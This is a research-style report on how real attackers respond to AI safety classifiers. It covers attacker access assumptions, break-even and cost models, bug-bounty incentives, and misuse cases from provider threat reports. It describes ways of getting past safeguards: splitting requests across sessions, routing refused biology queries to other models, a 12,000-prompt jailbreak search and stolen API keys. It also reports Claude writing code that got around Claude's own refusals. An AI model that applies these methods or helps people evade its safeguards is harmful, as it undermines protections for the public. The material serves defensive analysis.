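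The survey found that researchers overestimate attackers' access in two main ways. Of the 16 poisoning papers reviewed, 13 assumed that the attacker controls 10–30% of the training data, but respondents tended to take either very little or a great deal of their data from public sources. A comparison with 11 papers on evasion without access to the model shows that researchers also assume attackers can make unusually many queries.

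| Queries an outsider can send | Evasion papers that need this many | Respondents who allow this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.5% |
| Under 100 | 2 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 7.4% |
| Over 100,000 | 0 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | 15.6% |

(The other 19.1% gave no answer.) Most of the papers are in a row that fewer than 5% of respondents chose, but the mismatch is smaller than this suggests, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows 50,000. Summing the rows shows that such an attack is possible against at least 24% of the respondents' systems. One that needs only a few dozen queries might be possible against up to 44%. Reducing the number of queries makes an attack more practical, but the existing attacks are still relevant.

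The survey covered all kinds of AI systems, and only about one respondent in seven worked in cybersecurity. It also recorded which attacks are possible, and criminals may not use most of them. Attackers usually have less access to software that watches a network for break-ins than to the systems in the survey as a whole. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders aren't supposed to be able to query such software, and describes blind changes, made without any feedback, as the most practical attack. The paper also says that no real intruder is known to have used gradients, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent evidence.

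### Is a robust model worth the cost?

If attackers rarely use gradients, a company might reasonably decide not to defend against attacks that use them. Raff and colleagues argue that most companies have no immediate need for a model trained to be robust. Training one can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation, and the result is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of antivirus software, which becomes worse at detecting new malware when it is hardened against deceptive attacks.

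Raff and colleagues offer a simple model of the trade-off. Let *A* be the accuracy of the ordinary model, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, *z* the accuracy lost by making the model robust, and *k* the cost of a successful attack divided by the cost of an ordinary mistake. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as it gets anything else wrong. Leaving out training costs, the expected costs per input are

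ordinary model: (1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *kp*

robust model: (1 − *A* + *z*)(1 − *p* + *kp*)

The two are equal when *z* = *Akp* / (1 − *p* + *kp*). If a successful attack is no worse than any other mistake (*k* = 1), this reduces to *z* = *Ap*. If accuracy is 95% and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having, so it can give up at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy.

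But the answer depends heavily on *k*. If a successful attack is ten times as bad as an ordinary mistake, the robust model can lose 8.7 percentage points of accuracy and still break even. If an attack is a hundred times as bad, the model can lose 48 points. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that in loan fraud the costs can differ by orders of magnitude. In the invented AI service from the start of this report, only 1 conversation in 100,000 was harmful, but if missing one were as bad as 10,000 ordinary mistakes, the break-even loss would again be almost 9 points. The break-even calculation therefore supports Raff and colleagues' advice for a company whose worst case is an annoyed customer, but it can support the opposite advice for a company trying to prevent help with weapons.

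Raff and colleagues also reviewed eight cases that others had described as real-world attacks, and most turned out to be demonstrations by researchers. In the clearest crime, fraudsters targeted a Chinese government tax office, using stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a facial recognition check and then submitting false invoices for $77 million. Raff and colleagues would have registered people in person and given them a cryptographic key, which needs no change to the classifier. The antivirus product Cylance was harder to protect. Researchers reverse-engineered it and found which content it trusted. Because anyone can buy antivirus software and study it for as long as they like, Raff and colleagues accept that a robust model was one of the few good options.

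Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at Sophos, had made a similar argument in public in July 2022. He asked why his team should prioritize gradient attacks when so many more common ones already got through. For a criminal business, he wrote, the expensive part is building a tool that produces varied attacks that share no telltale marks. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if anyone used them at scale. Battista Biggio, a well-known researcher in the field, replied that his work was meant to make attacks harder and to show that some detectors don't learn what people think they learn. Apruzzese and colleagues thought both were right, because Berlin was talking about mass attacks and Biggio about subtle ones.

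### What if the simple attacks stop working?

Attackers may use simple methods because those still work. A phisher who can interfere with a commercial detector by blurring a logo has no reason to learn the mathematics behind more complex attacks. Evidence gathered while simple methods work shows how much effort today's filters require, but little about how much effort attackers could make. The history of spam suggests that they will make more if they have to. According to AI Village, spammers kept finding new methods as defenders brought in new models. Raff and colleagues also concede that if a company improves only its accuracy and its ordinary security, an attack on the model itself will eventually become the easiest one left. They expect governments, banks and companies that supply models to others to be the first to need robust models.

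This is also a weakness in their formula, which treats the share of attacks, *p*, as fixed. In practice *p* depends on the defences. It may rise when another route closes and fall when the classifier gets harder to beat. A company that measures a low *p* today may be getting that result because attackers have an easier route elsewhere.

Measuring *p* is hard because the attackers in the record are mostly the ones somebody noticed, and an evasion that works perfectly leaves no incident report. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of the classifier's decisions, which would catch some of the attacks that the phishing study could not have caught. By the same arithmetic as for an empty bounty, ruling out a share above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 checks that find no attack, and ruling out a share above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. Each check also has to be good enough to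 recognise an attack that fooled the classifier. This is feasible for spam, but probably not for very rare and very harmful requests.

Berlin argued that varied attacks take a lot of engineering. Since 2022, AI models that write code have become able to do much of that work. A criminal whose malware gets blocked could have a model produce many reworked versions and send them until one passes. This would still be trial and error without gradients, but much faster. All three case studies date from 2022 or earlier, so they can't show how common this has become.

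Gradient tests may be useful even if criminals never run them. In response to the objection that real attackers don't compute gradients, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that they would search in much the same way, but by trying random changes and keeping the best one. On that view, gradients are a faster way to find weak points that a patient attacker could also find by guessing. A gradient test can show that a weak point exists, but not how long guessing would take to find it. For a criminal who pays for every hour and every lost account, that time may decide whether the attack is worth trying.

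## Who misuses AI models, and how do they respond to being blocked?

A company that runs an AI model can often see how an attack is developed, because attackers ask the model for help and return when something goes wrong. A spam filter, by contrast, receives only the finished message. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google regularly publish reports on the misuse they find. These reports make up most of the public record of attackers who use AI models with intent to harm, but the companies choose what to include.

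The longest is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations that Anthropic shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. Those behind them include Russian spies, extortionists, state propagandists and a company that filled its dating apps with invented personalities. Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable or new, and warns that they aren't typical.

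### Weapons engineers in Yemen

One group in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. It used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, instead of software engineers to write and tune the guidance software and run flight simulations. The group ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code.

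Anthropic's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the group's requests. The members hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions, so that no single session showed the whole project. They eventually fired a guided rocket in a test that apparently failed, and within hours they were asking Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. Anthropic banned their accounts, but by then they had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude.

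A high rate of blocking mattered less here than it would in a bug bounty, where an attempt can fail because one question stays blocked. The Yemeni group needed help with a long series of ordinary engineering problems. When Claude refused to help with one, the members could reword the request, solve the problem themselves or move on to the next.

### Scientists who went around the classifier

In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked every exchange in which a user sought help with a particular grant application. The applicants proposed gain-of-function research (work that gives an organism new or stronger biological properties) on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, at a military institute. In a bounty, this would have counted as a complete success for the defence.

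Anthropic's investigators then traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform's developers sent the traffic through the United States and used a service that doesn't store conversations. They knew refusals annoyed their customers, so they had built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse.

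Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relays. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was developing the platform on ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. The developers also changed the routing to send biology requests to more permissive models, and wrote a pre-release test that failed if a forbidden request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developers described the job as reducing excessive refusals. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit the write-ups, which now emphasised functions the virus had lost.

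These developers treated refusals as a fault in their product and fixed it by sending the requests to a different model, rather than trying to get past the block as a bounty hunter would. The scientists using the product may not have noticed. Bounties measure how many hours it takes to find a jailbreak, but that time was irrelevant here because nobody needed one.

A second researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on how avian influenza adapts to mammals. The classifiers had more effect in this case. The researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are in Anthropic's weakest class of models and have lighter safeguards. Anthropic estimates that the uplift (how much more someone can do with a system than with other available tools) was mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and much smaller than a stronger model would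 have given. It credits its classifiers with keeping the researcher on the weaker models. That is plausible, but people also stay with old models out of habit or to save money, and this researcher moved to Haiku 4.5 only after Anthropic retired Sonnet 4.

Anthropic does not assert that these scientists intended harm. They are working researchers, and the same experiments could help others recognise a dangerous strain early or develop a vaccine. Anthropic banned them after they had disguised their location and, in its view, the purpose of their research. The researchers themselves may not know the intent behind their work. Anthropic cites the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat, where most of the thousands of scientists employed thought they were doing basic or defensive work. These cases are therefore good evidence of what capable, persistent people do when a classifier blocks them, but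 weak evidence about people who want a weapon.

In three more biology cases, the classifier blocked little. One customer of another reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a full grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifier allowed it because the project was about weakening a virus. Two other researchers redesigned venoms and toxins, mostly for medical purposes, and the classifier allowed most of that work because it is designed to keep novices away from known weapons. Anthropic concludes that no classifier can sort such requests by intent, and that the company should offer these abilities only to verified users.

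### An extortionist who collected bounties

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it. Anthropic banned several suspected affiliates, one of whom broke into a software provider and took data belonging to thousands of its customer organisations. Claude helped this person understand the provider's systems and build tools to export the data in bulk.

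The same person claimed to have collected bug bounty payments of $2,000 and $5,000 through HackerOne, the company that ran Anthropic's first classifier bounty, from two companies that they had also broken into and extorted. They also seem to have read published bounty reports to learn about their targets. This is one criminal's own claim about two small payments, so it doesn't show how common the practice is. But if the claim is true, the same person can be both a bounty hunter and an attacker who intends real harm. Ethics screening might not exclude this person, because a record of paid, legitimate reports would make them look like a good candidate.

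One of the other affiliates went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. When the affiliates found a victim's API keys (codes that let a program use a paid AI service), they switched their own work to those keys. They used one key for about three weeks, at the victim's expense and in the victim's name.

### 832 banned accounts

Unlike case studies, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) shows how common different kinds of misuse were among 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned other accounts in that period, but the sample includes only those with enough detail to match against MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Two thirds of the people behind these accounts had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 had used it for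 lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others inside a network.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for how threatening the person seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. Security engineers often multiply such factors, which makes the risk zero if any factor is zero. Guru and colleagues added them so that someone who built working malware would still score highly without a known victim. Investigators can use the score to decide which accounts deserve attention, but it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

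Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% to 56%. With hundreds of accounts, that change is far too big to be chance, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The ratio of higher-risk to low-risk accounts rose from about 0.5 to about 1.3. If Anthropic had become two and a half times better at catching higher-risk accounts relative to low-risk ones, that alone would explain the whole rise. That would be a large improvement in six months, so some of the rise probably reflects a change in the attackers.

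Requests for malware development also became less common, while requests to search a network for user accounts and to extract data automatically became more common. This fits the researchers' view that attackers are moving from preparation to live break-ins, but it could also mean that the company got better at spotting live break-ins. The score includes the model's contribution, so it could rise just because newer models gave more useful answers.

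Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. Guru and colleagues removed skill from the risk score and found that skill correlated with the rest of the score at only *r* = 0.28 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.34, across 832 accounts), so it accounts for about 8% of the variation. Using many different techniques was no better a sign, at 0.27. Using Claude for lateral movement was the best sign. The 54 accounts that did so scored 56.4 on average, against 46.8 for the whole group.

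The study covers only attackers Anthropic caught, so it doesn't show that skill hardly matters among attackers in general. Suppose investigators notice an account only if its owner is obviously an expert or is doing something obviously dangerous. Harmless beginners would then be missing from the data, and the beginners who remained would be the dangerous ones, which would make skill look less important than it is. Experts who hide well would also be missing. Still, low skill is no reason to dismiss an account, since many low-skilled people in the study made serious requests.

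### Google's and OpenAI's reports

Google's investigators also respond to break-ins at other companies, so they sometimes find AI misuse that doesn't involve Google's own models. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes Xanthorox, an underground service that its sellers advertised as a private, self-hosted AI for making malware. It actually ran on several commercial products, including Google's Gemini. Google found that criminals struggle to build their own models and depend on established ones, which has created a black market in stolen API keys.

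A criminal who pays for an "uncensored" AI may still be sending requests through a commercial company's safeguards, which is mostly good news for anyone who builds classifiers. But one person can also find a way past those safeguards and sell it to many customers, who need no skill with language models.

A Chinese group that Google calls UNC795 used Gemini several days a week to fix code and do research. Gemini refused to build capabilities that broke Google's rules, but the group kept using it for everything else, because each refusal blocked only one request and the tool was still useful.

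The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes more organised misuse than before. State-backed groups were using software that opens accounts automatically and relays that pool accounts from several AI companies, so a single ban disrupts them less. Google also found criminals with a working attack on a previously unknown software flaw. It was highly confident that they had developed the attack with an AI model but did not believe the model was Gemini, so it would have missed the case if it had looked only at its own users.

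OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) contains the clearest example of an operation that went ahead after a refusal. In October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI's investigators searched for the hashtags in the report and found them on several websites, alongside posts that didn't appear to come from OpenAI's models. The user's other reports mentioned Chinese models running on local computers, where no outside company could block requests.

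The campaign failed, and the most popular of its YouTube videos that OpenAI found had four views. Another case in the same report suggests that the refusal was not the reason, because who posted the text seems to have mattered much more than its quality. In that case, a Russian operation had ChatGPT write seven posts in one go, and six of them appeared on different accounts. One got more than 150,000 views and another got 57, in line with how many followers each account had.

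OpenAI knew about the Takaichi campaign only because its user wanted help with the paperwork. Users give themselves away through routine requests surprisingly often, including some who are careful when they ask for something forbidden. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that had ChatGPT edit work reports that discussed how to avoid detection. In Cambodia, a romance scam worker asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

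### People who planned violence

Spies and fraudsters repeat their work, so a company has many chances to notice them. Someone planning a single violent attack may leave much less to find. On 10 February 2026 an attacker killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. According to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026), staff had investigated the account for signs of violent intentions and considered referring it to the police. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack, as officers confirmed in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

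CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the shooter's second account only after police published her name. In a letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI wrote that it already had a system for finding banned users who return, and promised to improve it. The system had missed her even though OpenAI's staff had thought her dangerous enough to discuss with the police.

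Court filings from December 2026 give a more detailed and more damaging account. They quote the attacker's chats and allege that OpenAI failed to alert the authorities despite internal warnings, according to *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (McQue, 2026). CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* reports that an amended lawsuit also alleges ChatGPT helped with making a gun part and generated elaborate scenarios of mass shootings. The people suing OpenAI naturally choose the worst passages, but they are quoting conversations that the company might never have published.

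Other cases are less well documented. In late August, police in Montreal arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack and alleged that he had used AI in possible preparations. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, opens *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* with the arrest, but notes that the details are still secret, so nobody outside the case can tell whether a safeguard blocked any of his requests.

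### What people do after a block

Few of the people in these reports attacked a classifier directly. Many gave it less to detect, often by hiding their purpose. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that a Chinese state-backed group told Gemini it was a security researcher trying out a tool. Someone buying equipment for Russian defence customers did not need a cover story, because each request was an ordinary commercial query.

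Dividing the work has a similar effect. Anthropic describes an Iranian who developed malware and phishing pages through free accounts. Claude refused nine out of ten of this person's openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the person split the work into small, harmless-looking jobs across separate sessions. A test of only openly malicious requests would have shown the 90% refusal rate without revealing this weakness.

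One AI lab searched systematically for jailbreaks by sending Claude more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different way to extract its private reasoning. It then used the few that worked in a much larger operation. The lab's aim was distillation, which means training one model on another's output. A company with engineers and a commercial reason to make millions of requests can recover the cost of such a search, but someone who needs only a few answers probably can't.

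Attackers also borrow or steal access. One French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and related organisations for a month using only stolen API keys, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. Another criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days to try to reach an unreleased Claude model, but failed. Buying cheap access is also risky. One reseller promised customers discounted Claude, secretly supplied a different model, and stole their login details to sell to other resellers.

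The last response is displacement, in which an attacker who is blocked on one tool, model or route switches to another. The table lists the clearest examples.

| Who | What got in the way | What they did next | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists' platform | Refusals, then a ban | Sent biology requests to other models, and was back on Claude within days | Anthropic |
| Avian influenza researcher | Classifiers on the stronger models | Worked with weaker models | Anthropic |
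| The AI lab Zhipu | Fable 5's safeguards on hacking | Moved to Opus 4.6 and another US company's model | Anthropic |
| Alibaba | Ban on a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts | Quickly moved its traffic to a second pool | Anthropic |
| User linked to Chinese police | ChatGPT's refusal to plan a campaign | Apparently went ahead without ChatGPT | OpenAI |
| Tumbler Ridge attacker | Ban on her account | Used a second account | CFJC Today |

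The Zhipu case is the best evidence that safeguards influence which model people choose. Zhipu wanted to copy American models' hacking abilities, and Anthropic observed Zhipu employees switching models expressly because they judged the safeguards elsewhere to be weaker. In most of the other cases, the reason for switching has to be inferred from the order of events. The user linked to Chinese police, for example, may have had other models ready before ChatGPT refused. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already noted that more and more of the operations OpenAI disrupted seemed to use several models, and someone already using several can easily switch when one refuses.

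The moves also differ in how much help the attacker loses. The influenza researcher ended up with a much weaker assistant, while the Tumbler Ridge attacker ended up with the same product. A company that counts both as successful blocks, because it stopped the original request or account, will overestimate how much harm it has prevented.

### Who is missing from the record

Each provider can report only the misuse it finds. A conversation on a local model leaves no record with any provider, and the virologists' platform chose a service that kept no record either. People who give up after a refusal don't prompt an investigation, so they are missing from the reports too. The reports show that displacement happens, but not how often. If nine in ten blocked users gave up and the tenth moved to another model, the published cases would look much as they do now.

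Court records have a different bias because they start from an attack or an arrest and work back to the chats. They include people whom the provider missed, but hardly anyone who asked for help and then did nothing. Undercover tests are another check. In November 2026, Meyer reported in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* that federal investigators posing as ordinary users had obtained help planning such attacks from four leading chatbots.

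Providers also can't see what an operation does once it leaves their platform. OpenAI estimated from the Cambodian scammers' own messages that they were dealing with hundreds of targets and taking in thousands of dollars a day. It couldn't verify either figure, and scammers have reasons to exaggerate when reporting to their bosses.

The companies also have a commercial interest in what they report. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI labs, which are its competitors, of copying its models. It also concludes that advanced biology belongs in programmes for verified users, which it can sell. Apart from one distillation case, it reports no misuse involving its Fable or Mythos models. But Mythos isn't open to the public, and Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it was available for at most three of the nine months that the report covers. The lack of other cases is therefore limited evidence for Fable's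 safeguards.

Some of what Anthropic reports is more convincing because it embarrasses the company. Anthropic admits that Claude wrote code for getting around Claude's own refusals, and that in one Chinese surveillance operation Claude complied across many sessions without being stopped by any safeguard. Outsiders have confirmed parts of other cases. All Eyes on Wagner, a group that investigates Russian influence, tipped Anthropic off about propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic and independently identified the people involved.

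Tips like that could help to estimate how much the companies miss. Biologists count fish by catching and marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If a provider's own detection finds *n*₁ operations, outside tips lead to *n*₂, and *m* appear in both, the total is roughly

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Suppose a company has found 200 operations by itself, and outsiders then report 20, of which it already knew about 5. The estimated total is 200 × 20 / 5 = 800, so the company has missed about three quarters of them. The method assumes that the two ways of finding operations are independent, and they probably aren't. A group careless enough for journalists to notice is also likely to be easier for a classifier to catch, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The most careful groups would be missing from both counts.

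## How do motive, money and skill change an attacker's effort?

When a classifier blocks someone, they can keep trying, switch to another tool or stop. Their choice depends on how much they value success, how likely another hour of trying is to bring it, and what they would have to give up for that hour. Even with rough numbers, we can see that a person who wants to do harm may try much harder or much less hard than a bounty hunter.

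### Is another hour worth it?

Suppose an attacker finds ways past a classifier at an average rate of *p* per hour, and a success is worth *V* to them. Each hour costs *c* in labour, computing and accounts. It also brings a small chance *q* of getting caught, which would cost them *F*. Trying for another hour makes sense as long as

*pV* > *c* + *qF*

The results of Anthropic's first bounty are consistent with a rate as high as about one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours of work. At that rate, each hour is worth an average of $25 to someone seeking a $25,000 prize. A professional who can earn $50 an hour elsewhere should stop, though a student might carry on. If the same jailbreak were worth $1 million to a state weapons programme, each hour would be worth $1,000, and hiring the professional at $50 an hour would be a minor expense.

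The inequality also gives the lowest success rate at which an attacker should continue, which is (*c* + *qF*)/*V*. With costs of $50 an hour and no risk of punishment, the bounty hunter needs at least one success per 500 hours, while the state programme needs only one per 20,000. A company would need about 60,000 hours of testing without a success, roughly 20 times what Anthropic's first bounty provided, to show that the programme would be wasting its money.

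The risk of punishment can matter as much as money. If each hour of attacking carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of arrest, and the attacker regards prison as a $1 million loss, the expected penalty is $100 an hour. A fraudster who would make $25,000 from a successful attack should then give up at once. The penalty hardly affects someone whose own government is paying for the attack, and it doesn't apply to a bounty hunter, who has permission to attack.

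Real attackers don't know *p*, and each failure gives them a reason to lower their estimate. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that the classifier has a weakness they would find at a rate of one per 100 hours, and that otherwise there is nothing to find. The best time to give up is then after

*T* = 100 × ln(*V*/(100*c*) − 1) hours

At $50 an hour, an attacker would quit after 139 hours for a $25,000 prize and after 529 hours for a gain of $1 million. The gain is 40 times as large, but the attacker persists less than four times as long. If the weakness exists, the attacker seeking the $25,000 prize has a 75% chance of finding it before quitting, so the one seeking $1 million would spend many of the extra hours looking for a weakness that doesn't exist. A rich attacker might do better to hire several people with different ideas than to pay one person to keep going.

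### The next best route

A rational attacker won't pay more for a bypass than for the next best way of getting the same thing. If another route would cost *S* and work equally well, the value in the model is the smaller of *V* and *S*. The figures below are invented.

| Who | Gain from the answer | Cost of the next best route | Value of an hour at one success per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty hunter | $25,000 | No other route | $25 |
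| State programme with no alternative | $1,000,000 | No other route | $1,000 |
| State programme that could hire a consultant | $1,000,000 | $20,000 | $20 |
| Fraudster who could use another model | $5,000 | $100 | $0.10 |

The bounty hunter has more reason to attack the classifier than the state programme does, because the prize is only for breaking that particular classifier. The state programme could ask an available consultant instead, and the virologists' platform could use a competitor's model.

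A prize winner is also paid for the answer itself, whereas an attacker usually gains only if the rest of the plan works. If the state programme has a 1% chance of completing all the other steps, an answer worth $1 million in a finished project is worth only $10,000 today.

### Earlier models of attackers' costs

Researchers have used cost models of this kind since the early days of spam filtering. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game in which a spammer changes a message only if the change costs less than getting through is worth. In the paper's experiments, getting through was worth 20 units and each added word cost 1, so the spammer would add up to 20 words. An ordinary filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages when the spammer changed nothing, and all 481 when the spammer made the best changes. A filter designed to anticipate those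 changes missed only 93.

That result depended on knowing the spammer's exact costs and gains, which Dalvi and colleagues admitted was unlikely in practice. It also covered only one round. When they let both sides keep adapting, the filter's performance swung between two levels and never settled.

Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* (2005) drops the assumption that the attacker already knows how the filter works, so the spammer has to learn by sending messages and seeing which ones get through. This search takes effort, and the disguised advert it produces sells less than the original. Against filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, the median search took between 9,000 and 261,000 queries, depending on the type of filter and the words the spammer could use. More than half the time, the resulting disguise cost the spammer at most 17% more than the minimum possible.

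Florêncio and Herley (2011) explained in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* why attackers leave so many easy targets alone. An attack has to make money on average, across everyone the attacker tries it on. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into their bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names would cost far more than it earned.

Herley argues in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* that most targets escape because no attacker picks them. The internet then had about two billion users, so even two million criminals would have been outnumbered 1,000 to one and couldn't have given every user persistent attention. They had to find the few targets worth attacking, which was expensive. If 1 target in 10,000 is profitable and a criminal needs 1 attack in 20 to pay, the criminal must find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among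 the rest.

AI companies can't expect the same protection, because the few leading models are well known. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley says that attackers who spend effort on each victim need value that is visible and concentrated in a few places, as it is with leading AI models. But his point about profit still applies, because making money from a break-in is often harder than getting in. A network of infected computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

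### Attackers who avoid work

Criminals also reuse old tools for a surprisingly long time. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, start from the fact that writing an exploit (a working attack on a software flaw) takes a lot of effort, while running it again costs almost nothing. If *N* computers have the flaw at first and their owners fix them at a rate λ, the number still open to attack after time *t* is

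*N*e^(−λ*t*)

An attacker has no reason to write a new exploit while the old one still earns enough. Suppose a million computers have a flaw, and every six months owners fix 90% of those still vulnerable. An attacker who needs 5,000 victims can use the same exploit for about 14 months.

Allodi and colleagues tested the idea on attack records from more than a million computers running Symantec's security software. Attackers mostly used one exploit for each version of a program. When two attacks came 1,000 days apart, they still used the same exploit in about 20% of cases. Attackers did exploit two flaws in Internet Explorer 7, but the second exploit was largely a copy of the first, so it took almost no work to write. Allodi and Massacci had already estimated in *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (2015) that an exploit lasts about two years before a new one replaces it.

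The pattern may also arise because only a few people can write good exploits and they have no time to write more, although Allodi and colleagues think the busy underground market makes that less likely. Their statistical model explains only about 13% of the variation in how many computers each pair of attacks reached. But if laziness is even part of the reason, a lack of new jailbreaks in real misuse is weak evidence that jailbreaks are hard to find, because attackers may already have one that still works.

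### What happened when Google paid more

The best measurement of how effort responds to money comes from ordinary software flaws. In July 2024 Google raised the rewards in its main bug bounty, after barely changing them since 2013. The maximum reward for a flaw in its most important systems, the highest of four tiers, rose from $31,337 to $101,010. Rewards in the lowest tier stayed the same.

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2026) compares the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. The study used Google's internal records of 957 confirmed flaws reported by 487 people, excluding duplicates and anything connected with grants or special events. The comparison group was Google programmes that had kept their rewards the same, with 367 flaws reported by 199 people.

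In the table, elasticity is the percentage change in the number of flaws divided by the percentage change in the average reward Google paid. At an elasticity of 1, doubling the reward would double the number of flaws. The first two figures for the highest tier can be calculated from other figures in the paper.

| Flaws | Per month, before and after | Change in average reward paid | Elasticity (95% interval) |
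|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 → 48.3 | +177% | 0.21 (0.09–0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 → 15.3 | +230% | 0.24 (0.08–0.58) |
| Exceptionally good reports | 1.5 → 4.7 | +157% | 1.34 (0.36–5.39) |
| Highest tier | 0.3 → 3.3 | about +124% | 7.24 (2.20–32.44) |

Google's count of flaws in the highest tier rose from about six in 18 months to about 20 in six months. The total rose much less, and part of that rise may have been unrelated to the rewards. The researchers fitted one trend line to the months before July 2024 and another to the months after, then measured the jump between the two. For all flaws the jump was about 10 a month, but the 95% interval ran from −8 to 28, so there may have been no jump. For the highest tier it was 2.3 a month, and chance alone would produce a jump that large less than 3% of the time. The comparison programmes showed no significant change in any kind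 of flaw.

After rewards rose, about as many newcomers sent their first report each month as before, but they included a small group who were unusually productive. Existing participants also turned to more valuable targets. Wang and colleagues suggest that participants are either professionals, who seek the highest rewards, or people who happen to notice a flaw while using Google's products and would report it for any reasonable reward.

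The exact elasticities aren't reliable, and the one for the highest tier could be anywhere from 2 to 32. The average reward paid also rose by 76% in the comparison programmes, where the published rates hadn't changed, so other factors evidently affect it. New code may have contained more flaws, and news of the higher rewards took time to spread. When the researchers left out Google's cloud products, the rise in the total disappeared, but the rise in the highest tier remained.

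Before July 2024, Google received about one report in the highest tier every three months. Many of the people able to find such flaws were probably working on something better paid, so the low count was weak evidence that few flaws were left. A jailbreak bounty that nobody claims could mislead in the same way. The total hours spent searching might not reveal the problem, because a few skilled newcomers would add little to them. OpenAI's decision to double its top biology reward to $50,000 may therefore matter even if it attracts few extra applicants. But Google's records only include people willing to report what they find, so they can't show how criminals respond to money.

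### What exploits and jailbreaks are worth

Some attackers can sell an exploit to a broker instead of reporting the flaw to the company. Brokers buy exploits for flaws the software's maker doesn't know about and resell them, often to governments. Wang and colleagues note that brokers tend to offer orders of magnitude more than bug bounties, but for a much narrower range of flaws.

In September 2023 the Russian broker Operation Zero offered up to $20 million for attacks on iPhones and Android phones. Paganini (2023), in *Russian zero-day broker is willing to pay $20M for zero-day exploits*, reports that the broker said the end user was a country outside NATO. ForkLog lists the current top offers of Crowdfense, a broker in Dubai. Legal contests pay less. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own*, reports that participants in the October Pwn2Own contest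 earned over $1.2 million in total, for attacks on targets that also included printers and AI coding tools.

| What the buyer or organiser pays for | Published amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone or Android attack, Operation Zero | Up to $20 million | Paganini |
| iPhone attack, Crowdfense | Up to $7 million | ForkLog |
| Android attack, Crowdfense | Up to $5 million | ForkLog |
| All Pixel 10 attacks at one contest | $560,000 in total | Kovacs |
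| Flaw in Google's most important systems | Up to $101,010 | Wang and colleagues |
| Universal biology jailbreak | Up to $50,000 | OpenAI |
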